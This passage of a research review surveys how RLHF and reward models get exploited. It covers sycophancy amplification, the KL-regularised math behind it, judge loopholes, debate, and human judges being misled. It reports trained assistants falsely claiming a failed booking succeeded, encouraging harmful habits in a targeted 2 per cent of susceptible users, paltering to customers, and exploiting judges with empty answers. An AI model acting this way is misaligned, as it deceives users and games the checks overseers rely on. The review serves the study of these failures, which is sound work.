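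A curve based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and slightly better when the researchers made the verdicts noisy. The √(log M) curve had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies. Returns diminish sharply under both curves. Under the √(log M) rule, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only about 40 per cent, and doubling the KL divergence that the data can support would require roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

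The theory treats outputs as unrelated draws, whereas a real reward model learns about one summary from verdicts on similar ones, so the fit is encouraging. But it covers only best-of-N and a calculated approximation to the ideal KL-regularised policy. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy or use human verdicts. They report that a 2024 study by Rafailov and others found the same rise and fall with DPO-like methods, so the problem persists without a separate reward model.

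### How agreement spreads

If judges favour answers that agree with the user, an accurate reward model learns the same preference, and training may strengthen it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out exactly when training strengthens it.

They start from the ideal solution to the KL-regularised objective, in which each output's starting probability is multiplied by exp(λ × reward) and then rescaled. Let g be 1 for outputs that endorse the user's false belief and 0 for the rest. The share of endorsing outputs after training is the average of g × exp(λr) divided by the average of exp(λr), with both averages taken over the reference policy's outputs. Subtracting the original share leaves

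change in share = Cov(g, exp(λr)) / average of exp(λr)

The denominator is always positive, so the change has the same sign as the covariance. Endorsement becomes more common exactly when endorsing outputs tend to have a higher value of exp(λr) under the reference policy. The formula also applies to any other trait, such as length or a confident tone.

Suppose 40 per cent of the reference policy's answers endorse a false belief and score 1, and the rest correct it and score 0. At λ = 1, the endorsing answers have a weight of 2.718 and the others a weight of 1, so the average weight is 0.4 × 2.718 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.687. The covariance of score and weight is 0.412, and dividing it by the average weight gives an increase of 24 percentage points in the share of endorsing answers, from 40 to 64 per cent. At λ = 3 the share reaches 93 per cent. Best-of-N also raises the share, to 64 per cent for N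 = 2 and 87 per cent for N = 4.

If 1 per cent of the answers endorsed the belief at the start, the same reward would raise the share to only 2.7 per cent at λ = 1. A policy that almost never endorses the user's belief is therefore partly protected against a biased reward, at least while λ is small.

Average scores can mislead when λ is large. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 90 per cent of endorsing answers score 0 and the other 10 per cent score 3. Endorsing answers then average 0.3, and light training at λ = 0.1 slightly lowers their share, from 40 to 39.6 per cent. At λ = 1, their share rises to 54 per cent because training strongly favours the few that score 3. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only the early stages of training, would expect the share to fall.

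Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the average reward favours endorsement exactly when the log-odds of judges preferring the endorsing answer are positive on average. Judges can therefore prefer the endorsing answer in most comparisons while the average reward still favours correction. For example, if they prefer it 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it 99 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.09 and the reward slightly favours correction.

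One experiment tested how often publicly available reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistake. It used factual questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For every question, the reward models scored 64 generated answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged a first answer by asking whether the model was sure.

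The researchers then checked whether this leaning predicted the effect of optimisation. As N grew, best-of-N returned more endorsing answers on questions where the reward favoured endorsement, and fewer on the others. This is partly expected, because best-of-N selected on the same reward model, but the researchers had measured the leaning on answers from a different language model, so it was not simply a property of one set of answers.

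The figure of 30 to 40 per cent also means that the reward favoured correction on most questions. The figure comes from answers written under instructions to endorse or correct, which may differ from what a policy produces by itself. Shapira and colleagues also found that a PPO-trained version of a model was more sycophantic than the version before it, which fits their account. They note that OpenAI blamed a 2025 regression in GPT-4o on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

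Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief:

penalty = the larger of 0 and (1/λ) × log(m₁/m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(λr) over the reference policy's endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the 40 per cent example the penalty is exactly 1, which cancels the endorsing answers' advantage and keeps their share at 40 per cent. Shapira and colleagues prove that the policy trained with this penalty is the closest, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, among all policies that prevent an increase in that share. Because the penalty differs for every prompt, they also derive a simpler version with one penalty for all prompts, which prevents an increase on average.

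The penalty only stops sycophancy from growing, so a reference policy that is already sycophantic stays sycophantic. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement and knowledge of which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a similar signal. The detector could be a linear probe, which detects agreement from a model's activations. Any detector makes mistakes, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them.

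### Simulated users with weaknesses

A chatbot trained on its own users' ratings can learn something about who is rating it, because users describe their circumstances in the conversation. Paid judges usually reveal nothing about themselves, so a policy trained on their ratings can only exploit weaknesses they share.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with language models playing the users. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. The model talked to these users, received the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down, and went through repeated rounds of KTO training. The conversations covered emotional support, travel booking, advice about risky choices and political questions.

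The booking task resembles Lang and colleagues' software installation example. The assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that the user could not see, and the tool returned an error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant reported the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it raised doubts about the trip or asked for more information as if nothing had gone wrong.

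In the emotional support task, the researchers made only some users susceptible. These users rated the assistant highly when it encouraged a harmful habit, and their background descriptions suggested that they depended on it. The other users seemed independent and gave such encouragement low ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. A policy that can distinguish the two groups gets more reward by treating them differently. The effect persisted when the susceptible users were not described as gullible.

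Ordinary testing could easily miss this behaviour. An assistant that always gave harmful encouragement to 2 per cent of users would appear to behave well in 98 per cent of conversations. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the policy trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored about the same as the original model. Those tests don't contain the personal details that trigger the behaviour, so in testing nobody judged how the policy responds to them.

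Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding general safety data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful before each round. This often helped, but in the booking task it led the assistant to stop falsely claiming success and instead discourage users from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

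Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. This reasoning is itself an output, and they point out that it may not describe how the model arrived at its reply.

The study shows that a common training method can produce a model that finds and exploits a small group of users if their ratings reward harmful behaviour. It doesn't estimate how many real users give such ratings, because the researchers chose the proportion of simulated users who would. They acknowledge that the simulated feedback is not representative in every setting and call the risky-choice task unrealistic, since its simulated users had a good experience after making the harmful choice. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users behave in roughly this way. That condition seems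 easy to meet in the booking task, where nobody can see the error and users don't need to be vulnerable.

### Top ratings and misleading claims

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured both ratings and truthfulness. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In their main test, an assistant in an online shop can see a table of product features, while the customer sees only the prices and asks about one feature. The researchers controlled what the table showed about that feature for the cheapest product. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

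| What the table said | Assistant claimed the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80 per cent of replies earned the top satisfaction rating of five, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48 per cent increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including unsupported claims and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Paltering was associated with a larger fall in the value of the customer's decision after training (0.89) than before (0.49), on a scale where the best purchase scores 1 and an unsuitable one scores −1.

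A language model, not people, supplied the judgements that trained these models, although the method is called RLHF. The models came from *RLHS*, in which Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the judge and made 10,000 training comparisons for each task. *Machine Bullshit* attributes its satisfaction ratings to "evaluators", but in the setup it takes from *RLHS* the evaluator is again Llama-3.1-70B. A third model, o3-mini, labelled the misleading language. The main result is therefore that a policy trained on one language model's judgements made more false claims to that model.

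Liang and colleagues checked the labels with two studies involving 1,200 and 300 people. Participants often disagreed about what counted as misleading. The labelling model matched the majority 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and always did when at least 80 per cent of participants agreed. The figures in the table depend less on such judgements, because the researchers knew what the assistant had read about each product.

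They also tried to find out whether the assistant had become confused about the facts or had stopped reporting them. To estimate its belief, they asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then calculated

index = 1 − |correlation between estimated belief and stated claim|

An index near 0 means the claims follow the beliefs closely (or consistently reverse them), and one near 1 means the two are almost unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still largely had the correct information but had become less committed to reporting it. The measure relies on probabilities that a customer never sees, but it doesn't read the activations. The model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match the information it uses when talking to a customer.

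The increases were much smaller outside the shop. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four kinds of misleading language rose by about 8 to 10 per cent. The shop created an unusually strong incentive to mislead, since the customer couldn't check any claim before giving a rating.

*RLHS* includes some evidence that the problem also occurs with people. Two hundred participants each shopped with one of two assistants. One had been trained on immediate ratings, and the other on ratings the simulated judge gave after seeing some of the consequences of the purchase. Participants initially gave the two assistants similar average ratings, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether their purchases met their requirements, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. Regret rates were 64 per cent for the first assistant and 23 per cent for the second.

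Like the simulated ratings, the human ratings did not reveal the difference until participants could see the outcome. The study used only ten shopping scenarios with prewritten replies, and it did not include the model from before either kind of training. It is more direct evidence for delaying ratings than for how much harm the immediate ratings had caused.

### Predicting what a policy will exploit

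Many developers now use language models as judges in actual training, including for mathematics problems whose answers a simple rule can't check. The weaknesses of these judges therefore matter in themselves, not only as stand-ins for human weaknesses in research. Some judges accept certain answers that contain no solution. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked whether a developer could predict, before training a policy, which weakness it would exploit.

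Their prediction uses how often the starting policy already produces a given kind of empty answer and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying these two rates by the number of answers in each training step gives the weakness's exposure, the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. With 256 answers per step, a kind of empty answer that the policy produces 2 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time has an exposure of 3.1. Another kind that the policy produces 0.5 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of 1.2. The first should spread sooner, although the judge is better at rejecting it.

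Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against seven model judges in 36 main runs, tracking 14 kinds of empty answer. A separate program, hidden from the policy, checked which answers were correct. Exploitation took hold in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first weakness to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The weakness the judge accepted most often was the first to spread in only 6 runs, and the one the policy produced most often was first in 2.

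A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9 per cent accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93.3 per cent accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge was also more likely to accept some of the empty answers, which are too rare in an ordinary test to affect its accuracy much.

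Exploitation occurred only on problems that the policy usually failed. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several answers to each problem and rewards each one according to how it compares with the rest of its group. If the judge accepts only one answer out of eight, that answer's relative reward is 2.47, compared with 0.54 for each accepted answer if the judge accepts six. An empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts on a hard problem is often the only success in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

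The predictions were also mostly correct in further runs where the researchers recorded them in advance. In four runs, they blocked one weakness with a rule, as a developer might after discovering it, and exposure correctly predicted the next weakness to spread in three. In six others, they set up the run so that exposure and one of its two components gave different predictions, and exposure was correct in all six. However, exposure predicted only the first weakness to spread. In several runs, another weakness later replaced the first, usually one that the judge accepted more often.

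Lyu and colleagues obtained these results only after adding empty answers of these kinds to the policy's earlier training data, where they made up about a quarter of the examples in most runs and 3 to 3.8 per cent in the six later ones. They did this because the unmodified policy produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts and did not learn to exploit the judge within the 300 training steps of the control runs. It is still unknown whether the same calculation works for weaknesses that arise naturally, in larger policies or over longer training. A developer can also calculate exposure only for weaknesses that someone has already thought to test.

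## Experiments with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF leads a policy to exploit the weaknesses of real people as well as simulated judges. They found that RLHF made a policy's wrong outputs more convincing to people but hardly improved its accuracy. Other researchers later found faults in the training setup that may explain much of this result, at least for one of the two tasks.

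### More approval without more accuracy

One task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had established which answer was correct. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. The policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

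Wen and colleagues trained both policies with PPO, starting from models with 7 billion parameters. They trained the reading policy twice, once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions and once with a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

The study had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so it used a reward based on how the judges worked. In a pilot, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, close to the correlation between judges (0.63) and higher than that of the true reward (0.49).

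The final evaluation used only human judges. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. After a practice round, Wen and colleagues had dropped ten other candidates from each group for problems such as blind agreement, cheating or carelessness. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

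| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on QuALITY arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

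Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, judges ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so its rise is not due to the trained policy failing on different questions.

The error rate rose for most individual judges (71 per cent in the first case, 76 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the third), so a few gullible judges did not cause the change. The judges did not try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on answers in the reading task from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds against 540).

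According to the judges' comments, the reading policy's arguments were more consistent after RLHF. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained policy's inventions were more relevant and sometimes included convincing statistics.

The trained policy's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so judges relied on tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test that a judge wrote, but only 26.8 per cent of the tests in APPS. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of them, but its clear layout made the error easy to find. The programming reward made this kind of result likely because it favoured programs that passed simple tests, and the judges also wrote simple tests.

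Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward and had people judge 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and judges' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than before. The reading policy's arguments often left judges unsure, since training had rewarded it only for choosing the correct answer. This suggests that the imperfect training rewards, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused most of the harm.

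### A probe that did not transfer

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect wrong outputs by applying a probe to the policy's activations. They adapted the probe from earlier work on sleeper agents, which are models that researchers train to misbehave, in this case by writing flawed code, when a trigger appears in the prompt.

The original probe needs only two short examples, one in which a model answers "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "no". The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the probe scores a new output by how far its activations point that way. On a sleeper agent, the probe would give a randomly chosen flawed program a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen sound one 99.3 per cent of the time. On Wen and colleagues' trained policy it did little better than guessing, even after they replaced the direction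 with a small neural network and searched for the best layer and training settings.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) interprets this result as a failure to transfer from one task to another, not as evidence that the policy has no internal signal of its errors. This caution is reasonable because a sleeper agent's training gives it two distinct modes of behaviour, which a probe can tell apart. A policy that writes a faulty program may have no separate mode for doing so, and may not represent the program as faulty. Training a probe on the policy's own correct and incorrect outputs would be a fairer test of whether the policy's activations contain useful information.

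### A reward model without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) planned to extend this work and first re-ran its code. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports two problems with the reading task. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. The code also cut the story given to the policy to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average story's length.

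GPT-4o judged that about 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. It is not a perfect judge of this, but it chose the correct answer from the full story at least 92 per cent of the time.

These omissions limited how accurate the policy could become. If it could work out 13 per cent of the answers and had to guess the rest, its best expected accuracy would be 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.5, or about 57 per cent (somewhat more if the wording of some questions gave the answer away). It could still make its arguments much more persuasive, and the reward model could assess little else. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their policies answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

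They then repaired the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy write its reasoning before its answer. This time accuracy rose along with the proxy reward, from 49 to 72 per cent. (Their appendix gives 36 and 70 per cent.)

Another run kept the new model and the other changes but removed the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. In Chandna and colleagues' re-run of the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the proxy reward rose, but in this run it did not. The missing story therefore cannot be the only cause of that fall, although in their summary they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information. They count a run as reward hacking only if true reward falls. Wen and colleagues'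 main finding was that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same, and a run with flat accuracy could still produce that result.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that the limits were deliberate. They had withheld the story from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long article, as in earlier experiments where judges could not read the source text. They also argued that training software commonly truncates inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They still call the misleading behaviour unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

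Chandna and colleagues reply that the judges in the earlier experiments had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper never mentioned these limits. An appendix table in the paper does omit the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

The critique is limited because it repairs only one of the three cases, includes no human judges, and measures how often the repaired policy is right, not how convincing it is when it is wrong. In the programming case, Chandna and colleagues found that the training code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not re-run that training, and they would be somewhat surprised if truncation accounted for most of the effect. They accept that optimising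 for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strongly ordinary RLHF produces such behaviour.

### What the judges lacked

Unlike the reward model, the human judges had the passage, so their errors need a different explanation. They had three minutes, and most people take about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens. Training had made the arguments better at persuading a reward model that couldn't check them, and they also persuaded people who could have checked them with more time. The critique does not undermine this part of the result, because people approved 65 to 70 per cent of the wrong reading answers after RLHF, whatever had gone wrong in training.

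The policy had no way to know the right answer to most questions, so the result does not show that it knew the answers and hid them. Its behaviour may still fit Lang and colleagues' definition of deceptive inflation, which does not depend on what the policy knows, but a person in the same position would be bluffing rather than lying. A probe for known falsehoods might find nothing in such a policy, and asking it to report what it knows would not recover the answer.

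Access to the facts matters so much because it changes what training can most easily improve. Suppose the reading policy is right half the time and judges approve 46.7 per cent of its wrong answers, as they did before training on the Chatbot Arena reward. Out of 100 questions, they accept about 23 wrong answers. If the approval rate for wrong answers rises to 70.2 per cent and accuracy stays the same, they accept about 35. If accuracy also rises to 72 per cent, they accept about 20, even though they still approve 70.2 per cent of the wrong answers they see. Nobody has measured the approval rate for the repaired policy, so the last figure only illustrates how greater accuracy could outweigh greater persuasiveness.

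### Swapped choices

The judges in these experiments had a correct answer to find, whereas in most RLHF comparisons the judge's preference is itself the data. Developers assume that this preference is reasonably stable. Wu (2026) questions that assumption in *Aligning to Illusions*, a small single-author preprint.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, participants saw the chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked to give a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that labelled it as the participant's choice. Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness. In the original experiment, from 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps.

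The reasons people gave make the result less striking. In 21 per cent of the swaps, the reason fitted the answer on the page. One participant, for example, had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. But in 34.5 per cent, the reason fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen. These participants may have remembered their choice without noticing the swap, or noticed it and not bothered to object. In another 35.5 per cent, the reason was too vague to match to either answer.

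Wu's experiment suggests that people hold many of these preferences weakly and may not remember why they chose as they did, which makes a written reason weak evidence about a choice. It does not show that the original choices were wrong or random, because an ordinary labelling system records a choice when the judge makes it, before any swap could happen. A more direct test would show the same pair to the same person twice without a swap, which Wu lists as future work.

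### Training on corrupted labels

Wu also tested how much unreliable labels harm reward models, using a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons. Wu reversed between 0 and 50 per cent of the labels at random, then trained models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Reversing about 16 per cent of the labels halved the average gap between the smaller model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. For the larger model, the gap halved at about 33 per cent.

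The usual accuracy test hardly registered the damage. For the smaller model, accuracy at predicting uncorrupted verdicts fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent. The Bradley-Terry model helps explain this. If judges choose A with probability p, and a program reverses a share s of the labels, the data favour A with probability

p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × s

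Suppose answer A's true score is 1 point higher than answer B's, so judges choose A 73.1 per cent of the time. Reversing 30 per cent of the labels lowers that figure to 59.2 per cent and shrinks the fitted gap from 1 point to 0.37. A still ranks above B, so an accuracy test does not detect the change. Reversing 50 per cent reduces the gap to zero, and the data then contain no information about which answer is better.

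Random errors shrink the gaps and also change how reward models rank answers, because noise hides small differences in quality and leaves the model more dependent on simple features such as length. A developer could compensate for a proportional shrinkage by raising λ, but that would not correct the ranking. When Wu reversed the labels of the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps, the signal almost disappeared, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps did much less harm.

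Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N, choosing from up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The model trained on clean labels served as the true reward. Choosing from more answers raised the true reward less as corruption increased, and not at all when half the labels were reversed. Every corrupted model still gave its selected answers higher scores as the number of answers grew.

These results cannot be combined to estimate how much choice blindness harms RLHF. People missed 91 per cent of swaps, but that is not a rate of wrong labels, and Wu did not measure what share of ordinary labels would change on a second viewing. The best-of-N test also used a reward model instead of people to score the results.

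### Agreement, assertiveness and deference

Collecting more verdicts partly cancels out judges' random errors, but not their shared preferences for the wrong thing, such as agreement with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Sharma and others, who analysed Anthropic's comparison data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. The study also found that optimising for a model of these preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. Shapira and colleagues showed that training can strengthen such a preference well beyond its level in the original verdicts.

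Preferring answers that agree with the user can be reasonable, because users are often right. It is a mistake when the user is wrong and the judge can't tell, or would rather not hear it. Wen and colleagues note that Sharma and others' experiments with human judges used answers from a model instructed to deceive people. Those experiments therefore show how persuasive writing can affect a judge, but not how often ordinary training produces such writing.

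People also tend to approve flawed answers that sound assertive, according to a 2023 study by Hosking and others that Wen and colleagues cite. A confident tone can be evidence that an answer is right when the writer is confident only about things they know. Once training rewards the tone itself, the policy can adopt it whether or not the answer is right, and the tone stops being informative.

Judges may also defer to the model itself. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial answer and then discussed the question with a chatbot, knowing it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". By the end, the average probability they gave to the chatbot's preferred answer rose from 53 to 81 per cent.

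People could tell to some extent whether the chatbot was right. Talking to it multiplied the odds they gave its preferred answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong, so even a wrong chatbot moved people towards its answer on average. In 40 of the 72 conversations where people reached the right answer despite the chatbot's initial mistake, they had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose errors were consistent.

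### Helping the judge with arguments and checklists

If judges overlook errors because they lack time or knowledge, another model might point the errors out. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated mistakes for testing such methods, describes critique models, which write assessments of possible flaws in an AI system's output. This does not require anyone to read the system's activations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a finding by Saunders and others that larger models write outputs that are harder to critique but also become better critics. Whether a judge gains from a larger model therefore depends on whether its skill as a critic grows faster than the difficulty of critiquing its outputs.

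Recchia and colleagues tested two simple ways to help human judges. In the first trial, half of the 192 participants read model-written arguments for both answers before they talked to the chatbot. They were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 69 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The chatbot's own first answers were right 75 per cent of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by copying them.

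The second trial gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and argument, and half also received a list of things to check that GPT-4 had written. For a choice between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying, the list included looking up the two verbs that differed. Experts judged that for every wrong answer, at least one item on the list was likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

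The lists made no clear difference. Accuracy was 73 per cent with them and 74 per cent without, while GPT-4's answers were again right 75 per cent of the time. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong.

A judge who defers to the model can still have high overall accuracy. Someone who approved every GPT-4 answer in this trial would have been right 75 per cent of the time but caught none of the errors. Such verdicts would be useless for training because every output would get the same label. A better test of help is whether it makes judges more accurate when the model is wrong. In the first trial, the arguments for both answers improved accuracy in those cases, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

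In 2022, Bowman and others found that people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they talked to the chatbot for more than one turn. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained partly by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models learn what only people used to know.

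### Helping the judge with debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. Debate is meant to make false claims easier to reject, because an equally capable opponent can attack them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people across five experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

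By design, about half of the participants began with a false general belief about the subject. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. Another group questioned a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer that was equally likely to be right or wrong. Their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could be due to chance, but their confidence increased.

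Combining several judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled the verdicts of people who had read a debate, weighting each verdict by the person's stated confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate did not help, as accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after.

| Trial | Help | Error rate without help | Error rate with help |
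|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first trial | Arguments for both answers | 31% | 27% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second trial | A list of things to check | 26% | 27% |
| Carro and colleagues | A single adviser | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | A debate | 58.7% | 42.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | A debate and a confidence-weighted vote | 54.2% | 34.7% |

The rows are not directly comparable because Recchia and colleagues compared separate groups, both of which saw the model's answer, while Carro and colleagues compared verdicts before and after the help. The people who read debates started below 50 per cent, so guessing again at random would have improved their score. After reading the debates, they still scored only about 8 points above chance, so their verdicts would be very noisy training labels.

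A developer could keep only the verdicts that judges were confident in. People who had read a debate were right 61 per cent of the time overall, but 74 per cent of the time when they stated a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. This gain in accuracy might not last if a policy were trained on the verdicts. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, RLHF increased the number of wrong answers that judges approved with complete confidence, so a filter based on confidence would have let more of those errors through.

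Carro and colleagues also ran their debates with language models as judges, and the benefit mostly disappeared. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall was not statistically significant. The models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from the debaters than people did. Earlier studies also found that debate helps most when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see. A trial with simulated judges can therefore give a misleading estimate of how much the same debate would help people.

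The debaters in this study had not been trained against their judges. Carro and colleagues describe two other 2026 studies in which debaters were trained this way, with language models as judges. In one, training raised accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Neither result settles whether debaters trained on people's verdicts would become more truthful or only more persuasive.

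## Evidence from deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew which judge or program had supplied each reward. Companies that train chatbots combine rewards from several sources and publish little about the mixture, but their products can still show whether failures found in experiments also occur in ordinary use. OpenAI reported one such failure in 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

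### What developers report about human judgements

Human judgement is now one of several sources of reward for training AI systems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from two newer methods. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model judges the outputs, sometimes against a written rubric. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks them, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one.

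According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model to imitate good responses written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with rewards from "a variety of sources". When choosing these rewards, OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow its Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave. OpenAI doesn't say which rewards come from people and which from models or programs, or how it weights them.

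Anthropic still pays people to compare outputs. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, states that workers hired through outside platforms help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The card's description of the training process has one sentence on what follows the initial training on text, and that sentence gives the aim as behaviour that fits Anthropic's published constitution for Claude.

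Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning. It also states that Anthropic may train on a user's chats if the user presses a thumbs button or otherwise gives permission. A thumbs up may not act as a reward, since the company could use the conversation in other ways. The summary doesn't give the number of comparisons or how they were divided between human and model judges. Outsiders therefore know that human preferences still play some part in training Opus 5, but not how large a part.

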